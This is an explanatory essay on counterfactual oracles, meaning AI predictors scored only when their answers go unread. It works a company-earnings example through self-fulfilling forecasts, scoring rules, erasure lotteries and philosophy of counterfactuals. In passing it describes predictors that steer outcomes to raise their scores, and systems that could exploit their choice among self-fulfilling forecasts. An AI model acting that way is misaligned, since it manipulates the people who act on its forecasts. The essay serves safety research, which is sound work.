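# Whether the world in which an AI prediction has no effect is well defined

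## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and the predictor that answers as if unread

A forecast is performative when its release changes the probability of what it forecasts. A newspaper that predicts a run on a bank can start one. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there, and the road fills up. This matters for AI because one long-standing proposal for making a powerful system safe is to let it only answer questions. Such a system is called an oracle in the older safety literature, or more plainly a predictor. Its answers still affect the world because people act on them.

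One proposed remedy is to ask the predictor what would happen if its answer had no effect. It is not obvious that this instruction describes a single hypothetical world (the "no-influence world"), or that anyone could train a system on that world or check the system's answers.

People now have reason to read and act on AI forecasts. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) puts several systems level with the best human forecasters, though the human baseline dates from 2024. The co-founder of Mantic, a forecasting start-up, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that some customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions.

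### A company whose earnings depend on the forecast

Suppose a company will earn 6 units of money if nobody sees a forecast of its earnings. If people read a forecast of p, the company will instead earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p.

| What people read | What the company earns | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | none to measure |
| 3 | 6 | 3 too low |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 too low |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 too low |
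| 10.5 | 10.5 | zero |

A forecast of 6 is correct if it stays unpublished, but publishing it raises the company's earnings to 7.8. Publishing a revised forecast of 7.8 raises them to 8.88. If the revisions continue, the forecasts converge to 10.5, the only solution of p = 4.2 + 0.6p, with each round closing two fifths of the remaining gap. A prediction that is still correct after its release is self-consistent, and mathematicians call it a fixed point.

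Economists once doubted that a forecast could influence its outcome and still be correct. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the doubt to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that such a forecast could be correct if the outcome varied continuously with it. On a square graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome it causes on the vertical axis, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that an efficient procedure always exists for finding predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of accuracy, but adds that these predictions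 are not always desirable.

### Several correct answers

The company has one self-consistent forecast because its curve is a straight line with a slope below one. A curve that bends can cross the diagonal several times, and each crossing is a self-consistent forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts the probability of a bank run while depositors read the paper. With the response curve chosen there, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each produce a run with the predicted probability. All three forecasts are correct, but depositors are nine times as likely to face a run after the 90% forecast as after the 10% one.

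A good scoring system might seem to solve this problem. A scoring rule scores a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the probabilities q maximizes their expected score by reporting q, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The logarithmic rule, for instance, gives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. Under this rule, someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a higher score from reporting 70% (about −0.61) than from reporting 90% (about −0.76).

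But the definition takes q as given, and in the bank case the report itself moves q. Of the newspaper's three correct answers, 10% and 90% have the same expected score under the logarithmic rule, because a correct forecast's expected score depends only on its distance from 50%. The third answer, 60%, scores worse than either. So accuracy gives no reason to prefer the world in which the bank probably survives. The choice between 10% and 90% must depend on something else, such as a quirk of training, the order in which the system searches, or in the worst case something like a preference. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) makes the point with a start-up whose investors read the forecast of its success, where 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct once announced. The founder asked for a probability, but any rule for picking one of the three partly determines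 her company's future on grounds unrelated to her question. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit that discretion.

The problem remains even when only one answer is self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better. For example, suppose announcing probability p for an event makes its true probability 0.2 + 0.6p, so that only 0.5 is self-consistent. Their quadratic rule gives a score of twice the probability placed on the actual outcome minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so announcing 0.5 scores 0.5 whatever happens. Announcing 1 raises the true probability to 0.8 and scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on average. This forecast is false, but it scores better because announcing it makes the outcome easier to predict.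 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improving a score this way steering, as opposed to learning, and *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats it as a danger even when there is no self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Hiding the answer by lottery

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a remedy in a paper of 2017: the counterfactual oracle, a predictor that earns a score only when nobody has read its answer. Before each forecast goes out, a lottery decides whether an erasure event E takes place. In an erasure, the answer stays hidden from everyone until the question has resolved. Write o for the answer, F for the company's earnings, and I_E for a number that is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

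I_E × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, or its equivalent for a quantity such as earnings: minus the squared error, −(F − o)².

When the forecast goes out, the reward is zero whatever the forecast was and whatever the company earns, so readers' reactions cannot change it. The expected reward is therefore the probability of erasure multiplied by the average score in erasures. The answer o does not affect the probability of erasure, because the lottery does not depend on it. It does affect the score, but in an erasure it cannot change F, because nobody has seen it. The average squared error in erasures equals the variance of F given erasure plus (E(F | E) − o)², where E(F | E) is the expected value of F given the erasure event. The predictor cannot change the variance, and the other term is zero when o = E(F | E), so the best answer is E(F | E), which is 6 for the company.

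The argument holds only if the probability of erasure is above zero, because otherwise every answer has an expected reward of zero. The hiding must also work. If a clerk sees the answer and buys shares, F depends on o again.

The design does not require reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replaces it with plain sequence prediction. The system receives a history of observations with an erasure marker added at the end, and predicts the next observation. He points out that this removes the loop from the definition, since the system no longer has to find a number that agrees with its own consequences. Comparing the predictions made with and without the marker also gives a rough measure of influence. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams the actual and unread worlds side by side and likewise concludes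 that the system has no incentive to influence the actual world, because its reward depends only on the unread one.

Heitzig objects that this answers the wrong question. Once someone has read the answer, the supposition that they never learn it is false, and if the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes a world they are not in. The objection is plainly correct in the company example, where a reader who sees 6 will watch the company earn 7.8. How much this matters depends on what the reader wanted, since 6 is the wrong figure for next year's budget but the right one for judging whether the business is sound without the publicity. A warning is useful when people read it and prevent the harm, so a self-consistent warning of an accident, which comes true even after people read it, would have failed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks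 a predictor to identify future risks wants predictions that defeat themselves.

### The example as a causal model

The phrase "if nobody had read it" has a standard treatment in the theory of causation. A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes and of background variables set outside the model. For the company, let M be the message that readers receive and U everything else that pushes earnings up or down, averaging zero. Two equations are enough:

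M = o if the lottery publishes the answer; M = blank if the lottery erases it.

F = 6 + U if M is blank; F = 4.2 + 0.6M + U otherwise.

The intervention written do(M = blank) replaces the first equation with M = blank and leaves the equation for F unchanged. Average earnings are then 6, compared with 7.8 under do(M = 6).

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses a model of nearly this form, in which the outcome equals a base value plus a constant times the prediction. The model includes an arrow from prediction to outcome, which ordinary machine learning leaves out. But it has no separate value for publishing no forecast. The company needs one, because do(M = 0) represents a published forecast of zero, which yields 4.2.

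Intervening to make something happen differs from looking up the cases in which it happened. Suppose managers, rather than a lottery, withheld forecasts whenever sales looked weak, and the company earned 4 on average in those periods. The intervention do(M = blank) would still give 6. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that a bad economy may be the reason a party wins an election, so a forecast of the economy given that the party wins does not reveal the effect of its winning. The counterfactual oracle uses a lottery so that chance alone decides which answers are erased, which makes the average over erasures equal the result of the intervention.

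Statisticians often describe this with potential outcomes, the values that an outcome would take under each treatment. Ignoring U, the company's earnings have the potential outcome 6 under silence, 7.8 under a published 6, and 10.5 under a published 10.5. Only one of these is ever observed, and learning about the others from records requires two conditions. Consistency requires that the outcome observed under a treatment equal the potential outcome for that treatment, however the treatment came about. If a lottery erases the forecast, for example, the resulting earnings must be the ones that "nobody read it" was meant to describe. Positivity, or overlap, requires that every treatment being compared have a probability above zero in every relevant kind of case. Positivity fails if a fixed rule produced every prediction in the data, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the data then do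 not in general determine what the predictions did. Randomness in the predictions is one of the solutions they identify.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) sets out the usual method for working out, in hindsight, what would have happened in a particular episode: infer the background variables from what was observed, change the action, and run the same equations again. Suppose the company published 6 and earned 8.1, which is 0.3 above the average. If the extra 0.3 came from a warm summer, the company would have earned 6.3 had it stayed silent. If it came from one unusually excitable investor who read the forecast, the best estimate for silence is 6. Even an unlimited number of lotteries may not distinguish these explanations, because the forecast in each period is either published or erased, never both. Despite its name, the counterfactual oracle doesn't need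 to distinguish them, because it answers before the outcome is known and so needs only an average over erasures.

### What "well defined" can mean

A person who calls the no-influence world ill defined may be making any of several complaints.

The complaint may be that the description doesn't pick out a single answer. The bank example has this problem because three forecasts are self-consistent. A request to suppose that the answer had no effect can have the same problem. For the company, the result is 6 if the request means that readers see nothing, and 4.2 if it means removing the term 0.6p from the formula for published forecasts and keeping the rest. The first reading gives 6 only because the example stipulates what the company earns when nobody sees the forecast.

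The complaint may instead be that the description fits no possible world. Erasing a forecast is an ordinary event and involves no paradox, but other assumptions might. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI, which would let users ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that the system's output has no influence on reality. The assumption need not be true, but it must be internally consistent and must not contradict the training data outright. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so if B has probability zero, the result is undefined and any number the system reports is as defensible as any other.

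The remaining objection is that the answer exists but nobody can learn or check it in practice. If the company issues one forecast a quarter and the lottery erases one in a thousand, only one answer will be scored every 250 years on average. If the company publishes every forecast, the figure it would have reported had nobody read the forecast may still be definite, but it will never appear in the company's accounts.

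## Thought experiments about what stays the same when the answer goes unread

In the running example, the company earns 6 by stipulation when nobody reads a forecast. A real forecaster would have to specify why nobody read it. The forecast might be locked in a safe, the predictor might not have run that quarter, or its makers might never have built it. People would behave differently in these worlds, and the company could earn a different amount in each.

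*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay by Hudson and Treutlein, goes through several such thought experiments and concludes that the worlds developers have some idea how to train for are less safe than certain worlds that nobody knows how to train for. Much of the difficulty arises because people who want a forecast and don't get one will look for one elsewhere.

### The answer exists but nobody sees it

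Under the erasure lottery, everything up to the draw is the same as in our world. The predictor exists, investors have asked it their question, and it has computed a figure. It is hard to think of a smaller change that would leave the investors without an answer.

There is also a known method for training an AI to predict this world. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes it as ordinary learning from examples, except that the examples are chosen at random after the system has answered. The method is slow, and old records look like a quicker substitute, because the company's accounts from before the predictor existed show what it earned without an AI forecast.

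*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of language models used purely as predictors, explains that such records include no case in which the system's own prediction changed an outcome, and none in which it should have changed the outcome but did not. Training on them therefore gives the system no reason either to allow for its influence or to leave it out. A system that would answer 6 for next quarter can fit the old accounts as well as one that would answer 10.5, but erasures supply the missing cases.

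*Conditioning Predictive Models* warns against skipping the lottery and simply telling the system to suppose that people ignored its answer. Ignoring a powerful predictor is odd, and a system that looks for the most likely explanation may arrive at a sinister one. Suppose it gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hidden hostile AI that can fake any observation, and a 1 in 10,000 chance to people ignoring a good predictor of their own accord. If the hostile AI would make sure that people appeared to ignore the predictor, then the hostile AI is now ten times as likely as the innocent explanation, and the answer will mostly describe a world that the hostile AI controls.

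A random draw helps because a hostile AI can't make a truly random number come up more often, but only if the system's model treats the number as truly random. The study's conclusion about the whole approach is pessimistic. The odds above are invented, and the worry matters little for a system that assigns almost no probability to such an AI already being at large.

Even when the answer is hidden, people must also do whatever the question presupposes. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment after the answer is erased and the scorer can see the result. If doctors normally test only what the predictor recommends, erasing the answer means there will be no test result to score.

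### Asking again after an erasure

An investor who expected a forecast and received a blank page may well ask another predictor. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. Let E1 be the event that the lottery erases the original predictor's answer, and E2 the event that a lottery erases a backup predictor's answer. People want E(F | E1, E2), the company's expected earnings when both answers are erased. But if people respond to every erasure by asking the backup, the original predictor is scored when investors have usually read the backup's forecast. Its best answer is then E(F | E1), which differs from E(F | E1, E2).

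Suppose each lottery erases 1% of answers and nobody asks a third predictor. The backup earns a score only when both answers stay hidden, so it answers 6. In 99% of cases investors read that 6 and the company earns 7.8. So

E(F | E1) = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 7.8 = 7.782.

The lottery and the scoring have both worked as designed, and the original predictor still answers 7.782 instead of 6.

It gets worse if people keep asking until somebody answers. Let a be the answer that each of these identical predictors gives. After an erasure, people ask the next one. There is a 1% chance that its answer disappears too, which puts them back where they were, with expected earnings of a. Otherwise they read a, and the company earns 4.2 + 0.6a. The equation

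a = 0.01a + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6a)

has the solution a = 10.5, the self-consistent forecast. Replacing the 1% with any other erasure rate below 100% gives the same solution. Unlimited re-asking therefore cancels the erasure entirely, provided there is time for it before the company reports. It does no harm where the outcome would be the same with or without the next answer, but in those cases nobody needed the lottery.

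People can also re-ask without meaning to. Hudson and Treutlein point out that operators may rephrase a question or break it into parts, and that answers to different questions can be logically connected. If the lottery hides the forecast of profit while forecasts of sales and costs go out as usual, any reader can subtract. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a predictor to answer several questions under a single erasure event, with the reward

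I_E × (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)).

Putting sales, costs and profit under one lottery closes that particular leak, though someone has to notice beforehand which questions belong together.

A stronger remedy is to suspend all predictors from the moment an answer is erased until its question resolves. Nobody can then consult a backup, and the original predictor is scored on the world in which every answer stays hidden. The chance of a suspension depends on how the lotteries are run. If a firm asks 100 questions a quarter and each has its own 1% lottery, the chance of at least one erasure, and so of a general suspension, is 63%. Using one lottery for all the questions lowers that to 1%.

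But suspending all predictors for a quarter could itself affect earnings. If the suspension unsettled investors enough to cut earnings to 5.5, the predictor would learn to answer 5.5 and would give that answer in every ordinary quarter too. Even a single missing forecast may affect people who were expecting it.

### No answer is computed

The predictor may exist but not run. Investors see the same blank page as under the lottery, so the company should earn the same 6. The two worlds differ only if something else depends on the computation, such as another machine that runs a copy of it.

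Training for the case where the machine stays idle looks feasible. An operator could save the question and all the information available at the time, use a lottery to decide whether the machine stays idle, and run it on the saved material once the accounts are available. The saved material must contain nothing from after the question date, or the machine will learn to look up the result.

A refusal differs from an idle machine because people may read something into it. Heitzig treats a refusal as a baseline in which people receive no information, which works if the refusal carries none. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of Scientist AI that returns "noprediction" if releasing its answer would raise the estimated risk of harm by more than a set threshold compared with withholding it. A reader who knows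 this rule will take the refusal as a warning. If investors reacted to a refusal as they would to a forecast of 2, the company would earn 4.2 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.4. To recover the 6, the system would have to refuse at random, and investors would have to know that.

### This predictor does not exist

Hudson and Treutlein find a regress in imagining a world without the predictor, which seems cleaner than hiding its answer because nobody can read the output of a machine that was never built. Asking the predictor an important question is strong evidence that people want a predictor's answer to it. In a world without this predictor, they would still want one, so they would probably build a replacement and ask that. If the replacement works on the same principle, it predicts what would happen in a world where it does not exist either, and people in that world would build yet another.

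The arithmetic is easiest from the far end of the chain. Suppose that people eventually give up. The company then earns 6, so the last predictor they built answers 6. In the world where that predictor exists, people read its answer and the company earns 7.8. This 7.8 is the answer of the predictor before it, and when people read that, the company earns 8.88. If people would build n replacements before giving up, the original predictor's answer is

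10.5 − 4.5 × 0.6ⁿ.

Three replacements give 9.53 and ten give 10.47. If people would never give up, the answer is 10.5, the forecast that the supposition was meant to avoid. Publishing a forecast and revising it repeatedly gave the same figures earlier, but here all the revisions happen within one answer, before anyone has read anything.

The chain doesn't always settle on one answer. If drivers crowd onto any road forecast to be empty and avoid any road forecast to be full, successive predictors alternate between "full" and "empty", and the original answer depends on whether the number of replacements is odd or even. Hudson and Treutlein allow for chains that stop only because computing power runs out.

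When several answers are self-consistent, the starting point affects which one is reached. Of the three possible forecasts for Heitzig's start-up, 0.8 is unstable: a forecast slightly above or below it drifts away. If a better forecast always improves the firm's chances, a start-up that would succeed 75% of the time without any forecast ends up with a forecast of 0.1, while one that would succeed 85% of the time ends up with 0.9.

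The regress would be short for a question about a company's results this quarter, because nobody can design and train a capable predictor in the few weeks before the company reports. For a question about 2040, it could have many steps. But people today who lacked one forecasting system would rarely have to build another, because they could usually use one that already exists.

Training for a world in which the machine never existed is also much harder than training for a hidden answer, because a developer can't use a lottery to create that world for one quarter in a hundred. A developer could try to produce a system that is unaware of its own existence. Hudson and Treutlein say this would take either tools precise enough to find and remove the system's representation of itself, or training data so heavily censored that the system could not work out that it exists. Even a fact as simple as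 "machines can make predictions" might be enough for the system to work that out.

They would still prefer such a system if anyone could build it, because describing an imaginary world doesn't stop a predictor from influencing the real one. They compare the predictor to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still pick the answer that will impress their friends.

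### No predictor can exist

If nobody can build a predictor, the regress never starts. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that only a world of this kind rules out self-consistent forecasts that arise through several predictors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly recommends predicting a world without powerful AI, because even if nobody reads one predictor's answer, other systems may work out what it would have said, and people may act on what those systems report.

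That world is very different from ours. Hudson and Treutlein accept that it might still yield useful research on AI safety, but it would be a poor guide to policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. The company's earnings there could be almost anything, depending on how much the company, its suppliers and its competitors rely on forecasting software.

It is also unclear which machines must be removed. Existing software sometimes makes self-fulfilling predictions, as in a flash crash, when prices collapse within minutes. Human investors can do the same without machines, as asset bubbles show. Any cut-off would probably remove some harmless systems and keep some that influence what they predict.

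*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests approximating this world with events that would hold AI back, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, a severe solar flare, or a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. These might help someone who wants decades of imagined research. They are useless for predicting a company's earnings next quarter, because the disaster itself would change those earnings. They also leave some chance that a powerful AI already exists.

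Another option is to ask only about the past, which had no such predictors and is well documented. The risk, according to the study, is that a system may treat its own existence as fixed and predict only versions of the past that lead to it.

Nobody knows how to train an AI to predict what would happen in a world where predictors are impossible, because no lottery can make a question resolve in that world. Since nobody can check the answers either, Hudson and Treutlein fear that training may favour imaginary worlds that are easy to predict over accurate ones.

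A commenter on the essay proposed a closer alternative, in which predictors exist but something like a law of nature prevents anyone from reading their predictions. Building a replacement would then be pointless, and the regress would stop. A second commenter replied that people who got no answer from one predictor would say "what the heck" and build one that worked. The first commenter's law rules this out only if it covers all predictors, and the second commenter thought that would need something like a logical counterfactual, a supposition that contradicts a mathematical fact.

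The proposal stops the regress, but a law that blocks forecasts and allows other writing needs a definition of a forecast, which raises the problem of cut-offs again. People in that world would presumably also notice that they could never read a forecast, and would plan their businesses accordingly.

### A simple predictor stands in its place

Hudson and Treutlein trace many of these problems to the lack of any predictor. They suggest substituting a simple predictor that always gives the same probabilities. The real system then predicts what would happen if people read the simple predictor's output. People already have a forecast, so they feel less pressure to look for another, and the calculation ends after one step because the simple predictor doesn't respond to anything.

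For the company, a stand-in that always forecasts c gives the answer 4.2 + 0.6c. With c = 5 the answer is 7.2, and with c = 10 it is 10.2. The stand-in must forecast 3 to match the silent world's answer of 6, and nobody would know that without already knowing how investors react. So this world has a definite answer once someone has chosen c, but raising c by 1 raises that answer by 0.6. Hudson and Treutlein say that specifying a particular stand-in could be quite easy, and that letting the real system control the choice would be risky.

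The erasure lottery is fairly easy to adapt to this world. In a small share of quarters, the operator publishes the stand-in's figure, keeps the real system's answer hidden, and scores that answer against the accounts. Investors must not be able to tell which figure they have received, because a forecast they know is a dummy will not affect them in the same way. The operator therefore has to mislead investors occasionally, and some will trade on a number the operator does not believe.

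Another commenter suggested to Hudson and Treutlein that the system could suppose, as a matter of logic, that every predictor's readable answer is blank. They replied that they had not considered logical counterfactuals specifically, but that the result seemed comparable to replacing the predictor with a simpler system. In the company example, the two results are comparable only if investors would treat a blank as they would a forecast of 3.

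### Predictors that belong to someone else

Hiding one predictor's answer doesn't hide its competitors' answers. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as though people will read only the other's forecast.

In the company example, let the two answers be a and b, and suppose that investors react to either forecast alone as they would to a single published one. If a is hidden, investors read b, so a = 4.2 + 0.6b. If b is hidden, they read a, so b = 4.2 + 0.6a. Both equations hold only when a and b are 10.5, so the two predictors arrive at the self-consistent forecast while each correctly follows its instruction.

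A predictor's answer is lower when it is computed for a world where the predictor is absent than for one where it is unread, as long as people build no replacements. If the predictor that gives answer a is absent, only the other predictor remains. The other predictor's answer is computed for a world that lacks both of them, so it is 6. People read the 6, and a is therefore 7.8. With ten such predictors, each answer is 10.45. Hudson and Treutlein describe the general case as a process that goes one round deeper with every predictor added.

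A rival matters more when more people follow it. If b has only a tenth of the usual effect on investors when they see it alone, while a keeps its full effect, the equations give a = 6.30 and b = 7.98. Therefore, only a dominant predictor can come close to describing a world without forecasts.

If a rival analyst always publishes 9, whatever anyone else says, the 9 stays in place and earnings in the hidden-answer world are 9.6. If the analyst normally copies the predictor, the copying has to stop too, because it is one of the effects of the predictor's answer. The natural rule is to blank this predictor's message and let everyone else respond to the blank as they actually would. This gives one definite answer as long as nobody else's forecast depends on what the hidden answer would have been. If someone's forecast does, as with the pair of oracles, the loop returns, and with a less convenient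 equation it could have several solutions.

The rule still does not describe a world without AI forecasts. A definition of that world has to specify which systems stop making forecasts, when they stop, and whether forecasts already in circulation count.

The organisations would need a shared lottery to train for the case in which both predictors are silent. Two separate 1% lotteries would silence both in the same quarter only once in 10,000 quarters on average, or once in 2,500 years. A shared 1% lottery would do so once in 25 years. A shared lottery seems more plausible for public bodies than for hedge funds, because the funds would all have to give up their forecasts in the same quarter, when a trader with the only working predictor would profit most from it.

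Recent work has not settled how several predictors would behave together. Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single predictor and leave open whether it holds when several interact.

### The company's answer in each world

All the figures below are illustrative. They combine the company's earnings rules with an invented assumption about each world.

| World | Illustrative assumption | Predictor's answer |
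|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden | Nobody asks again, and no other predictor publishes | 6 |
| Answer hidden | People ask one backup, which a 1% lottery may also erase | 7.78 |
| Answer hidden | People keep asking until they get an answer | 10.5 |
| Answer hidden | One equally influential rival publishes, on the supposition that its own answer is unread | 10.5 |
| All predictors suspended | The suspension itself costs the company 0.5 | 5.5 |
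| No answer computed | Investors see an ordinary blank | 6 |
| No answer computed | Investors take a refusal as they would a forecast of 2 | 5.4 |
| This predictor does not exist | Nobody replaces it | 6 |
| This predictor does not exist | People build one replacement | 7.8 |
| This predictor does not exist | People never stop building replacements | 10.5 |
| No predictor can exist | The company loses its planning software and 1 unit of earnings | 5 |
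| Simple stand-in | The stand-in always forecasts 5 | 7.2 |

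## Philosophy of counterfactuals: whether the past changes to explain an unread answer

Two people can agree that the predictor computed a forecast that nobody read and still disagree about what the company earned, because they imagine different reasons why nobody read it.

Suppose two things can keep a forecast from its readers. Each quarter, the erasure lottery blocks it with probability 0.001, and the company then earns 6. A power cut blocks it with probability 0.004 but also stops the factory, and the company then earns 3. This quarter neither happened, so investors read a forecast of 6, and the company earned 7.8. What would it have earned if nobody had read the forecast?

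One approach is to leave the quarter as it was, power included, and take away only the reading, which gives 6. The other is to ask what would have kept the forecast from its readers. Power cuts are four times as common as erasures, so the answer is

(0.001 × 6 + 0.004 × 3) / 0.005 = 3.6,

ignoring the one chance in 250,000 that both happen in the same quarter. Philosophers have long argued over which kind of reasoning a counterfactual calls for.

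### Keeping the past and breaking a law

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis analyzed counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C resembles ours more closely, overall, than any world with A but without C. Lewis deliberately left the standard of resemblance open because he thought counterfactuals were vague. For example, he argued in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, it would be right in one context to say he would have used the atom bomb and right in another to say he would have used catapults, but not right to say both together.

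If the laws of nature are deterministic, the standard is hard to choose, because two worlds that obey those laws perfectly are alike at every moment or at none. A world in which nobody reads the forecast must therefore either differ from ours at every earlier time or break one of our laws somewhere. *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* sets out the same choice and quotes Lewis's reason for accepting the broken law, which is that large numbers of particular facts matter too and that a local violation is not the most serious kind.

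Critics then found a case in which resemblance seemed to give the wrong result. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust. But a world in which he presses it and the signal dies in the wire looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied by comparing four worlds in which Nixon presses the button:

- A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, against the laws, and he presses it. The laws hold from then on, and the missiles fly.
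- No law breaks, but the entire past differs from ours.
- The neurons fire, and then a second small miracle stops the signal. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, a tape has recorded the click, and he is still trembling.
- An enormous miracle removes the signal and every trace of what he did, after which the world is exactly like ours again.

If the ordinary judgement about Nixon is right, the first of these has to count as the closest. Lewis worked backwards from that to a ranking of what matters:

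1. Avoid large, widespread and varied breaches of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches ours exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance, even in matters that people care about greatly.

He fitted this ranking to judgements people already make, and said so. The ranking therefore isn't independent evidence that those judgements are right.

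In the company's case, the closest world is one where a tiny violation of the laws of nature stops the forecast from going out and the usual laws hold afterwards. In that world, the company earns 6. In another possible world, a miraculous order then lifts earnings back to 7.8. The company's accounts are closer to its actual ones, but the investors' trades and memories still differ, so the second miracle makes that world only approximately like ours.

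Lewis's ranking also favours hiding an answer over removing the predictor. In the closest world, the predictor still exists and investors have asked their question and are waiting for the answer, because removing any of this would mean departing from actual history sooner. But the ranking does not rule out investors asking a backup.

Lewis's account is less exact about when history changes. He allows a short transition before the supposed event. For example, a match lying a foot from the box has to be moved before anyone can strike it. He hopes that there are no detailed truths about how the transition would go. An hour-long vague transition hardly matters for quarterly earnings, but it could cover the whole episode if trading software acts on a forecast within milliseconds.

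### Keeping the laws and changing the past

People sometimes reason from a supposed event back to a different past that would have led to it, which is called backtracking. In an example that Lewis borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis accepts this second conclusion in a conversation that invites it, but thinks that people soon return to the ordinary reading, in which Jack would refuse. He also notes that backtracking goes more naturally with "there would have to have been" than with "there would have been".

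Some recent philosophers prefer backtracking in general because it needs no miracles. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives an example in which the two readings lead to opposite answers. A court orders an execution, a captain passes on the order, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would be alive if the first rifleman had not shot. On the non-backtracking reading, it is as if his rifle had jammed, so the second rifleman still shot and the prisoner is dead. On the backtracking reading, everyone behaves exactly as the model's equations require, so the first rifleman can only have held his fire because the court gave no order, which means that nobody shot and the prisoner is alive.

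Lewis had a practical objection to keeping every law. In a deterministic world anything like ours, small differences grow, so a lawful world in which the forecast went unread might differ from ours without limit, and nobody could say what happened in it. A structural causal model avoids this problem by leaving out the causes of its background variables, such as the lottery draw or the power cut. Changes to the past therefore go back no further than those variables.

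In the mathematical version, U stands for all the background variables as they actually were (the draw, the power supply and everything else that affects earnings), and U* stands for the same variables in the imagined world. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add a distribution, P_B(U* | U), which gives the probability of each imagined background for each actual one. The calculation then has three steps.

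1. Give every pair of actual and imagined backgrounds the probability P(U) × P_B(U* | U). Discard the pairs whose actual background doesn't fit what happened or whose imagined background doesn't make the supposition true, and rescale the rest so that they sum to 1.
2. Add up the probabilities over the actual backgrounds, which leaves a distribution over imagined ones.
3. Run the unchanged equations on those imagined backgrounds.

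If we suppose that nobody read the company's forecast, the quarter we imagine has an erasure, a power cut, or both. P_B sets the weight of each case. The company's records aren't enough to determine P_B, so somebody has to choose it.

### How the choice moves the answer

If quarters with both events are too unlikely to matter, the company earns 3 + 3w, where w is the share of the weight that falls on the lottery.

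| Rule for changing the background | Weight on the lottery | Company earns |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lottery may change | 1 | 6 |
| An erasure and a power cut count as equally small changes | 1/2 | 4.5 |
| Each counts in proportion to the square root of its probability | 1/3 | 4 |
| Each counts in proportion to its probability | 1/5 | 3.6 |
| Only the power supply may change | 0 | 3 |

None of these rules is eccentric. Von Kügelgen and colleagues offer a family of them in which P_B(u* | u) is proportional to

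P(u*)^α × exp(−β d(u*, u)),

where d measures the distance between the two backgrounds and α and β are numbers that the modeller picks. If an erasure and a power cut are equally distant from what happened, and β is large enough to make double changes negligible, the company earns (6 + 3 × 4^α) / (1 + 4^α). The three middle rows are this formula with α equal to 0, ½ and 1.

The answer need not approach 6 as the imagined world gets closer to ours. In a model by the psychologists Lucas and Kemp, which von Kügelgen and colleagues discuss, each background variable keeps its actual value with probability s and is otherwise redrawn at its usual odds. Raising s makes an erasure and a power cut less likely by the same factor, so the company still earns 3.6 when s is 0.99. At s = 1 nothing can change, so the question has no answer. To get 6, the modeller must fix the power supply and leave the lottery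 free, which means deciding in advance that the question excludes power cuts.

P_B also affects background facts unrelated to who read the forecast. In the earlier quarter, the company published 6 and a warm summer lifted its earnings to 8.1. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) builds P_B from distances, so the most likely imagined world changes only background variables upstream of the supposed event. The summer isn't upstream, so it stays warm, and with an erasure the company earns 6.3. If P_B instead redraws everything at its usual odds, an average summer replaces the warm one and the company earns 6.

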